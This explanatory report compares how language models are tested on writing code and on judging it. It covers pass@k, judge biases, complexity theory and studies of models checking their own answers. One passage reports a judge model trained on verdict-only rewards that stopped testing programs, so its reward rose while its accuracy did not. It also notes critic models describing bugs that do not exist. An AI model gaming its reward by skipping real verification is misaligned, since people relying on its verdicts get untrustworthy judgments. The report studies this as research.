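# Generative and discriminative evaluation of language models: testing skill at writing code and skill at judging it

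## What are generative and discriminative evaluation?

Generative evaluation tests a language model by having it produce an output, such as a program or a proof, and scoring that output. Discriminative evaluation tests how well the model can classify, rank or verify outputs that already exist. A model or person that judges a program is called the judge, and the model that wrote the program is called the generator. Code is convenient for comparing the two abilities because anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

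### One problem, two tests

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, a study of how well models understand wrong programs, give a small problem that shows the difference. Given a list of distinct strings, a program must return True if any two of them have the same length. For ["aa", "b", "ccc", "dd"] the right answer is True, because "aa" and "dd" both have two letters. For ["a", "bb", "ccc"] it is False. Here are two attempts in the language Python, lightly adapted from theirs:

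```python
# Program A
def same_length(s):
    lengths = set(len(x) for x in s)
    return len(s) > len(lengths)

# Program B
def same_length(s):
    for a, b in zip(s, s):
        if len(a) == len(b):
            return True
    return False
```

Program A collects the lengths into a set, which keeps only one copy of each value. If the set is smaller than the list, two strings must share a length, so Program A is correct. Program B goes through pairs of strings and returns True if it finds a pair with equal lengths. But `zip(s, s)` pairs each string with itself, so Program B returns True for any list that is not empty. That is the right answer for ["aa", "b", "ccc", "dd"] but the wrong one for ["a", "bb", "ccc"]. Gu and colleagues call such a program a counterfeit, meaning an incorrect program that a model might well write and that passes some weak checks.

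In a generative evaluation, the model is given only the problem statement and has to write a working program, such as Program A. In a discriminative evaluation, it is given the problem statement and a program, such as Program B, and has to decide whether the program is correct.

The words "generative" and "discriminative" have an older use in statistics, as names for two kinds of classifier. As Ng and Jordan (2001) describe them in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, a generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its label y, then predicts the label using Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier directly learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. Researchers on text classification still use the words that way, as Kasa, Gupta and colleagues do in *Generative or Discriminative?*. In this report, the words describe two kinds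 of test, and the same model can take both.

### The forms that judging takes

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies in which models judge software and sorts the judging by how many candidates the model sees at once. In pointwise judging, the model sees one program and gives a verdict or a score. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) uses a nearly minimal version, in which the prompt contains a task description and a candidate function, and the judge may answer only 0 or 1. In pairwise judging, the model sees two programs and picks the better one, so guessing scores 50%. Listwise judging extends this to three or more.

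*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, each with one good and one bad answer. Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped, and its score is the average over the two orders, because swapping the order alone could change a judge's accuracy substantially. Since exactly one answer in each pair is right, a judge can pick Program A over Program B because B looks more suspicious, without having established that A works. A pointwise judge evaluates one program at a time, so it can't rely on this comparison.

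A verdict alone doesn't explain what is wrong with a program, so some researchers ask for reasons too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also described bugs that did not exist, which makes critiques harder to use as a measure of judging skill. For example, a critic might correctly reject Program B but claim that it mishandles the empty list, when it correctly returns False. Somebody has to read the critique closely to notice that the reason is false.

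A counterexample avoids the difficulty. It is a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output, such as the list ["a", "bb", "ccc"] for Program B. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step check. A validator script first confirms that the input obeys the constraints in the problem statement. The tester then runs both the suspect program and a program known to be correct on that input, and the counterexample succeeds if the outputs differ. The models write a short program that prints the input, which makes very large inputs possible.

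Anyone can check a counterexample. A valid input that breaks a program proves the program faulty, but a failed search for one does not prove it correct, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict*. In their task, the judge must give a verdict and, if it rejects the program, a written diagnosis and a counterexample, though no counterexample is required if the program fails to compile. They score the verdict and the counterexample but not the diagnosis.

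Studies also differ in whether the judge can run the code. Jiang and colleagues test execution-free judging, in which the model works only from the text. Deng and colleagues give their judge a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run the program on its own inputs, but no access to the official tests.

### How tests settle what is correct

Both kinds of evaluation need a true answer to score against, and for code it usually comes from running tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Earlier evaluations usually compared a program's text with a reference solution, but programs with very different text can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that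 wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, which measures text overlap.

The labels in discriminative evaluation usually come from the same source. For generated programs, Jiang and colleagues label a candidate good if it passes every test and bad if it fails any, and then ask the judge to tell which is which. (Tests can miss faults, so some of these labels are wrong.)

The standard score for writing code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. With k = 1 it is simply the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass the tests, and compute

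$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at the same-length problem and two of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only wrong programs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Calculating pass@2 from pass@1 instead, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. It effectively puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be drawn twice, and the estimate is too low on average.

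For k above 1, the score assumes that somebody knows which attempt to keep. Chen and colleagues' model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose which attempt to keep, and 44.5% when they kept the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Current models do far better than these 2021 figures, but the gap between 44.5% and 77.5% gives a fair idea of how much a good judge could improve a generator's results without making it any better at writing code.

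### True and false verdicts

Measuring how well a model judges code takes more than one number. If two judges see the same 100 programs, and 90 are correct, the base rate (the share of correct programs among those they see) is 90%. One judge accepts every program without reading it. The other reads carefully but makes some mistakes.

| Verdict | Correct programs (90) | Wrong programs (10) |
|---|---|---|
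| Unread: accepts | 90 | 10 |
| Unread: rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Careful: accepts | 81 | 2 |
| Careful: rejects | 9 | 8 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The careful judge has a true positive rate of 81/90, or 90%, and a true negative rate of 8/10, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 89%. The judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. Its accuracy is 90%, higher than the careful judge's, although it never looked at a program.

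This happens because accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions set by the test. If b is the base rate,

$$\text{accuracy} = b \times \text{true positive rate} + (1-b) \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

Give the same two judges a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs and the careful one scores 85%, the other 50%.

Published test sets have very different base rates. Gu and colleagues use five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem, so guessing scores 50%. Deng and colleagues built the benchmark USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of an American programming olympiad. It has two faulty programs for every accepted one, so a judge could score 67% by rejecting everything. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, working without tools, did about as well as that, scoring 66.4% on the easier problems and 64.6% on the harder ones. Deng and colleagues also use an older benchmark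 in which every program is faulty, and they note that rejecting everything would earn a perfect score on it.

By contrast, programs that come straight from a strong generator are mostly correct. In an experiment in *JURIST* (2026), the model DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale made four attempts per problem on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A random pick among the attempts was correct 76.0% of the time, so a judge that accepted every attempt would be 76% accurate.

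A model can develop the same problem during training. Deng and colleagues trained a judge on programs of which 85% were faulty, and in one trial run they rewarded it for the verdict alone. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. It mostly stopped testing programs, and its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than one. In the final design, a correct rejection earns 0.05 points out of 1.00, and an input that breaks the program earns 0.75.

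Acceptance bias is the tendency to call programs correct whether or not they are. Some judges have the opposite bias. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy programs in two benchmarks when the prompt asked for a verdict with an explanation, but it also rejected more of the correct ones. If a study counted only the buggy programs accepted, GPT-4o's error rate would be zero. An evaluation therefore needs both the rate of accepting buggy programs and the rate of rejecting correct ones. Some measures combine the two and correct for guessing and bias.

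### Where the verdicts go

Model judges already make decisions about working software. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that more than 12,000 organizations run it automatically on every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase). The amount of code to review is also growing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that AI agents start 40% of pull requests on the site. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's output per engineer grew 200% in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that a team of agents now reviews nearly every pull request at the company.

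Judges also pick among attempts. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads the full record of an attempt to fix a software problem and answers YES or NO. The probability it gives to YES is the attempt's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real-world software tasks, keeping the highest-scoring attempt raised one generator's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one's from 67.0% to 74.6%. In the *JURIST* experiment, the trained judge's picks were correct 84.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for random choice and 87.0% for a perfect judge.

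The remaining use of a judge is in training, where its score is the reward from which a generator learns. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) found that rewards from running code still dominate, while rewards based on preferences between outputs are growing fastest. A judge has to do more for training than for selection. To select well, it only has to rank a correct attempt first, but in training every score matters, including the scores of near misses. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. A generator trained on one judge's scores improved steadily, but training on the other's became unstable and collapsed.

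Deng and colleagues observe that if a judge wrongly accepts a program, revision can stop before anyone fixes the fault, and if it wrongly rejects one, selection can discard a correct program.

Skill at writing code strongly influences which models people choose as judges. He and colleagues name models' "impressive coding abilities" first among the attributes that suit them to the role, using evidence from generative evaluation to support a discriminative use. Jiang and colleagues warn that strength in generating code does not necessarily carry over to judging it. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, used more direct evidence. It chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge partly for its score of 74.66 on CodeJudgeBench, and then compared the model's ratings with those of human annotators on 450 completions.

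## Is checking a program easier than writing one?

Choosing a judge for its coding ability makes sense if judging programs is easier than writing them, because a model that can write correct programs should then have little trouble recognizing them. The belief that checking is easier has a reasonable basis in computer science, but much of that basis doesn't apply to checking programs.

### The case for easier checking

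In one puzzle, 20 points have lines between some of them, and the goal is to give each point one of three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to color the points, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network of this kind. But checking a finished coloring only requires looking at each line once, and 20 points have at most 190 lines between them.

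The finished coloring is a certificate, extra information that makes a "yes" answer quick to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers all have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check are not quick to solve, but nobody has proved it. Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that people had considered it a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

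Many everyday tasks are like the coloring problem. In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives two examples. A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is and when checks are fast, can run in parallel, closely track the quality of solutions, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

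The essay also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei counts some data-processing programs as nearly symmetric, because following someone else's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing the solution. In Wei's account, good tests make code quick to check, but somebody has to write them beforehand, and a judge in a discriminative evaluation usually doesn't get to see them. The Instagram example doesn't help much here either, since a layperson clicking around a website tests only what they think to click.

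### A program comes without a certificate

In the same-length problem from the previous section, the counterexample ["a", "bb", "ccc"] proves that Program B is wrong. Program A comes with no similar proof that it is correct. A judge that accepts it is claiming that it works on every valid list, and has to work out why that is true. Even rejecting a program is easy only once somebody has found a counterexample, and models can fail to find one for problems they can solve.

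Whether an answer can be checked quickly can depend on how the question is phrased. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) argues that verifying can be harder than doing, using the traveling salesperson problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A 99-kilometer route is enough to prove that some route is shorter than 100 kilometers. But nobody knows a quick way to check in general that a given route is the shortest, because that claim is about all the other routes too. Asking whether a program is correct is similar to asking whether a route is the shortest.

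For programs in general the situation is worse than slow. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951, no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do. (A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.) Correctness for a given task is such a property. The reason is easy to see from a doctored version of Program A:

```python
def same_length(s):
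    mystery()
    return len(s) > len(set(len(x) for x in s))
```

Here `mystery()` stands for any computation that has no effect on the list. The function returns the right answer if `mystery()` finishes and never returns if it runs forever, so the program is correct exactly when `mystery()` finishes. A judge that gave the right verdict on every program could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it.

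Rice's theorem does not rule out checking programs in every setting. Programming contests limit the size of the input and the running time, so in principle a judge could run the program on every valid input, but there can be too many inputs to do this in practice. A problem whose input is ten whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 has 10³⁰ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. The theorem also allows people to prove that a particular program is correct. A programmer can even supply a proof that a computer checks, which gives the program the certificate it lacked. But the programs in the evaluations described so far come without such proofs.

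### From solving to judging

Perhaps a model that can solve a problem doesn't need a certificate to check a candidate solution. It could write its own solution and accept the candidate if the two agree.

If a problem's answer is a number, a model that has solved it correctly can judge any other proposed answer by comparing the two. This checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. Comparing programs is harder because two programs can look nothing alike and still do the same job. The model has to decide whether they give the same output on every valid input. This is called equivalence checking, and by Rice's theorem it is undecidable in general.

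Some benchmarks test almost exactly this step, in which a model that has solved a problem compares a candidate program with its own solution. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether pairs of Python programs submitted to programming contests were equivalent. Half the pairs contained two accepted programs, which counted as equivalent, and the other half contained an accepted program and a wrong one. The 17 models averaged 67.3% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 84.2%. When the researchers only renamed the variables in a program, the average rose to 76.4%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in recognizing the same behavior in a different algorithm.

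Those models date from early 2025 or before. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, built similar pairs from programs in C++, Java and Python. On Python pairs, o4-mini recognized 80% of the equivalent ones and 93% of the others. For a judge whose own solution is always right, these would be the true positive and true negative rates. o4-mini did much worse on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest of seven levels, the share of equivalent pairs that it called equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs that it called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. At the hardest level, a judge that compared programs this well would reject nearly half the correct ones and accept a third of the wrong ones, even if its own solution were correct.

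Newer models can do better, but it is hard to tell from this study how much better. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged. Both models were right on 19 of the pairs and both were wrong on 24. The researchers also checked 72 of the failures by hand and attributed 17 to problems with the labels.

A judge that accepts only programs equivalent to its own solution will also reject correct programs when a problem has more than one right answer, even if it compares programs perfectly. Suppose the problem asks for *any* two strings of the same length. Given ["aa", "b", "dd", "c"], one program returns "aa" and "dd" and another returns "b" and "c", so both are correct but they are not equivalent.

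A judge can do better if it can run code, because it can feed both programs thousands of inputs and compare their outputs. If the problem allows only one right output, any difference proves that at least one program is wrong, and the judge can usually work out which by hand. Agreement proves less, since the programs might differ on an untested input, or both might be based on the same misreading of the problem.

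A judge also doesn't have to solve the problem. Anyone who spots the faulty `zip(s, s)` in Program B can reject it without knowing how to write Program A. So a model that fails to solve a problem may still be able to judge some attempts at it.

### From judging to solving

The reverse argument is that a good judge can solve problems through repeated attempts. A model writes programs until the judge accepts one, and that program is submitted as the answer. The generation-verification gap, which measures how much a model gains from choosing among its own attempts, is based on the same idea.

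Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of being correct, independently of the others. With a perfect judge, it takes 1/0.05, or 20, attempts on average to get a correct program. This takes a lot of computation but is often feasible, so a weak programmer with a perfect judge can match a strong one if it makes enough attempts.

Now let the judge make one kind of mistake. It still accepts every correct program, but it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs it would score 95%, which sounds excellent. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and the judge accepts them all. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 50 of the 145 accepted programs are correct:

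$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.05}{0.145} \approx 34\%.$$

The search now ends sooner, after about seven attempts on average, and it usually ends with a wrong program.

More attempts don't fix this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of handing in a correct answer when there are at most N attempts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the result is

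$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in parentheses is the chance that the judge accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling. In the example *a* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.145, which gives these chances of success:

| Attempts allowed | Perfect judge | Judge that also accepts 10% of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
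| 10 | 40% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |

To raise the ceiling to 90%, the judge would have to accept fewer than 0.6% of wrong programs. Alternatively, if the generator improved so that half of its attempts were correct, the same judge would give a ceiling of 91%. How far judging can substitute for solving therefore depends heavily on how well the generator can already solve. Rejecting correct programs does less harm here. If the judge never accepts a wrong program, rejecting half of the correct ones only doubles the number of attempts needed.

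In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a practical limit to how much repeated attempts help when tests act as the judge. They had models write programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For some of the models, no number of attempts would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program submitted, the best number of attempts was often below ten and could be zero.

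The figure of 20 attempts also assumes that the model has a 5% chance of solving the problem at hand. An average of 5% could also come from a model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case trying again is useless. Real models fall in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

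Using several judges instead of one has a similar problem. On a related set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges, so a majority vote would accept them all.

### What the theory leaves open

These results don't show that models judge programs badly. Rice's theorem rules out a judge that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about 99% of the programs that people and models write. The theory of NP is similarly limited because it concerns how the work grows on the hardest cases as problems get larger. A model may fail at a small, easy check for unrelated reasons.

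Researchers still apply the theory to models rather quickly. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that verifying an answer is easier for a language model than generating one, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. This argument is weak, because even if P ≠ NP were proved, we wouldn't know whether a particular model checks answers carefully.

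*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the assumption that checking is easier on graph coloring, where checking has about as large an advantage in theory as it can. Checking a coloring only requires a loop over the graph's edges, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. It solved 16% of the problems in one attempt, but only 2% when it criticized and revised its own answers. When an ordinary program did the checking and GPT-4 got up to 15 attempts, it solved 40%. In a block-stacking task, by contrast, self-criticism raised its success from 40% to 55%. Complexity theory gave no reason to expect GPT-4's failure on graph coloring, though GPT-4 is an old model and its successors may well check colorings without trouble.

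Learning theory doesn't settle the question either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that generating valid outputs is, in a certain sense, harder than classifying them. Their judge is a language model that accepts any text to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when judging, apart from correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. But half of the texts in their judging test are valid, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. In practice, the wrong programs that matter are those a model is likely to write, and a judge built this way will accept a wrong program if its model assigns that program a high probability.

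In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion, that judging is harder than generating. In their setting, a learner sees only an endless series of correct statements. Earlier work had shown that such a learner can always eventually produce only new, correct statements, if the possible "languages" of correct statements can be put in a list. Karbasi and colleagues prove that telling whether another system's outputs are all correct is harder, and impossible for most such lists. Roughly, this is because a judge has to know where the boundary of what is correct lies, whereas a generator can stay well inside it. If the learner also sees wrong statements labeled as wrong, judging becomes possible for every such list.

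The two results don't contradict each other, because they are based on different definitions of judging and the judges had different information. Neither result predicts how often a trained model will accept a faulty program or reject a correct one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) accepts Wei's point that checking is often easier, but still argues for studying it as a capability separate from generation. That seems right for code in particular, because finding out how well a model writes programs and how well it judges them requires measuring both.

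## What did the first comparisons of the two abilities find?

Programming teachers compared people's skill at reading code with their skill at writing it long before anyone tested language models on either. They found that students who read code well usually write it well too. The first comparisons of the two skills in language models mostly used text rather than code, and their results differ on which skill is stronger.

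### Students who read code and write it

In 2001 an international working group asked students from several universities to write programs after their introductory courses, and most did not get close to finishing. The students may have been unable to break a problem into parts, or unable to follow code reliably. To test the second explanation, Lister, Adams and colleagues gave 12 multiple-choice questions to students in seven countries (*A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, 2004). Some questions asked students to work out what a short program would compute, which teachers call tracing. Others described what an unfinished program should do and asked which of four lines would complete it.

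Of the 556 students who took all 12 questions, 27% got at least ten right and 23% got four or fewer, when guessing would give three on average. In one question, a loop seems to count the elements two lists have in common, but it stops before it reaches the first element of each list. The correct answer was therefore 2 rather than 3, and 65% of students got it right. The study had no writing task, so it couldn't show whether the students who read code badly also wrote it badly.

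*Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) compared the skills in the same people, using the exam papers of 38 students in a first Java course. The students had to trace code, explain in plain English what a piece of code does, and write code. Writing marks had a correlation of 0.56 with tracing, 0.56 with explaining and 0.63 with tracing loops, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers first subtracted the part of each mark that a general essay question predicted, so the correlations don't just reflect good students doing well at everything. Loop tracing and explaining together accounted for 46% of the variance in writing marks.

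The correlation of 0.56 came from 38 students, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.75. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, repeated the study with more than 600 students of Python and again found strong correlations. They found little support for the earlier study's proposal that the skills form a hierarchy with writing at the top. Out of 151 possible arrangements of the skills, a simplified version of that hierarchy ranked between 9th and 125th, depending on the exam. The skills are too closely correlated for exam marks to show which depends on which.

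Nobody asked the students whether a program was correct, so none of this is quite discriminative evaluation. The closest question in the 2008 exam gave students code that sometimes crashed and asked them to explain why. The average mark was 25%, lower than for any other question, including the two writing questions (29% and 45%). This doesn't show that finding faults is harder than writing, since the question also required knowledge of how Java reports errors. Fowler and colleagues cite an earlier warning that there is no reliable way to determine how difficult a reading or writing question is, a problem that also affects comparisons of language models.

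### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that the two abilities come apart in models in a way that they don't in people. A person who can produce expert work nearly always understands it, they argue, but a model trained to reproduce expert work might manage without understanding. If g is a score for generating and u a score for understanding, their hypothesis for a task t is

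$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon.$$

If a person and a model produce equally good answers, the person should understand such answers better than the model does, by more than some margin ε. This claim compares models with people, so it could be true even of a model that scored higher at understanding than at generating.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model answers a question in its own words and, separately, is asked to pick the right answer from a list. One question describes Austin, who had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and asks why he did this. GPT-4 wrote a sensible answer about wanting to relax, but given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar". In interrogative evaluation, the model writes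 a text and then answers questions about it.

The selective test used 500 examples from each of 13 datasets, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and logical inference. The score for generating was the share of answers that crowdworkers found acceptable, whether the answers were written by GPT-3.5, by GPT-4 or by the people whose answers were already in the datasets. The human score for selecting came from crowdworkers who took the multiple-choice test. At least one model beat people at generating but lost to them at selecting on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on 7.

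In the interrogative test, the models often made mistakes about their own texts, for example when picking the best summary of an article they had just written. People who read the same texts did better.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores are now history. The problems with the comparison would arise with any model.

### Could the design produce the result?

The choice of wrong options made a large difference. On the summarization dataset XSUM, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones belonged to other articles, but only 19% of the time when the wrong options were harder. Random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time with five options or fewer, so something was probably drawing GPT-4 toward the wrong summaries.

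To make these harder options, the researchers changed up to two names or similar details in the source text and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. GPT-4 then had to choose between a person's summary and a fluent but wrong one in its own style. Crowdworkers in the same study often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative, so GPT-4 may have made some of its errors by preferring the better-written text. Style can't fully explain the errors, though, because people stayed accurate on the hard options.

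People also had an advantage because each human score was the majority vote of three workers, while the model answered alone. If each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the vote would be right 90% of the time. The workers agreed with each other in 90–97% of cases, so the real advantage was probably smaller.

For the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed that people would be nearly perfect at answering questions about texts they had written themselves, and did not measure this. Some of GPT-4's errors are also debatable. In one story, three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, sketches the house they will build. GPT-4 said that Bob sketched the house once. The researchers counted this as an error because Bob had sketched many designs over the years, but many careful readers would give the same answer as GPT-4.

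The study also found that on tasks where people scored higher at generating, they tended to score higher at selecting, and that this trend was steeper for people than for GPT-4. This comparison was across tasks, whereas the student studies compared individuals and found that better writers were better readers.

But both human scores depend on the same human-written answers. If one of those answers is bad, workers will call it unacceptable, which lowers the human score for generating. They will also be less likely to pick it from the list, which lowers the human score for selecting. Bad answers in some datasets could therefore make the two human scores correlate even if the abilities were unrelated. GPT-4's score for generating doesn't depend on those answers, so its two scores aren't linked in this way. The abilities may be more closely related in people, but the human scores are weak evidence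 of that.

The second half of the study, on images, provides little evidence about the two abilities in a single model, because Midjourney generated the images and other systems judged them.

In an experiment in the appendix, however, GPT-4 was often better at checking its own text than at writing it. It had to write text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth, and then say whether the text met them. This task is more relevant to code than writing a summary is, because a programming problem also has exact requirements.

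### Choosing among one's own answers

The scores in the paradox study are hard to compare directly, since writing acceptable answers 80% of the time and choosing correctly 80% of the time needn't take equal ability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, put the two on one scale. (This is a different team from the one that built CodeJudgeBench.) A model answers the same question several times. The score of an attempt picked at random is its generation score, S_gen. The model then sees all the attempts and chooses the best, and the score of its choice is its discrimination score, S_disc. The researchers compare the two by subtraction:

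$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}.$$

If three of four attempts are right, a random pick is right 75% of the time and a perfect chooser is right every time. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model's choice makes no difference.

The main experiment covered 14 models and four kinds of task: math word problems, trivia, questions that invite false answers, and general instructions. Here are the scores of five models on the first three, with the random attempt first and the model's choice second:

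| Model | Math problems | Trivia | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7 → 78.8 | 64.2 → 65.3 | 36.8 → 37.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

Across all the models and tasks, only two gains were statistically significant. Both were on trivia, and neither exceeded 3.2 points. Some weaker models did worse than random choice. With the LLaMA-2 Chat models, the researchers also tried putting more examples or worked reasoning in the prompt, but neither reliably helped.

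Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating than at generating, but DG-DIFF doesn't rank the two abilities. It shows whether a model's judging improves its output. A score of zero means that the model chose among its answers no better than chance, however good or bad those answers were. The possible gain also shrinks as the generator improves. GPT-4 Turbo could have gained at most 6.4 points on the math problems, because a randomly chosen attempt was already right 93.6% of the time.

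The statistics are also less negative than they look. The researchers took their own claim as the null hypothesis, the one that stands unless the data contradict it. Failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't show that it is true. They note that four of the strongest models gained on nearly every task. Of those models' 15 differences, 14 were positive, which would be surprising if the models were choosing at random. On trivia, the 14 models lost one point on average, but without LLaMA-2 7B, the other 13 gained 0.2 points on average.

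As with the summaries, the models did better when the wrong options were easier to reject. When the researchers replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, the models chose far better than chance. A model's own wrong answers are harder to reject, presumably because the model assigned them high probability when it generated them.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. They came before thinking models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so these scores are also out of date.

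### Facts that a model recognizes before it can recall them

People often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that language models show the same pattern during part of training, when they are better at verification than at generation.

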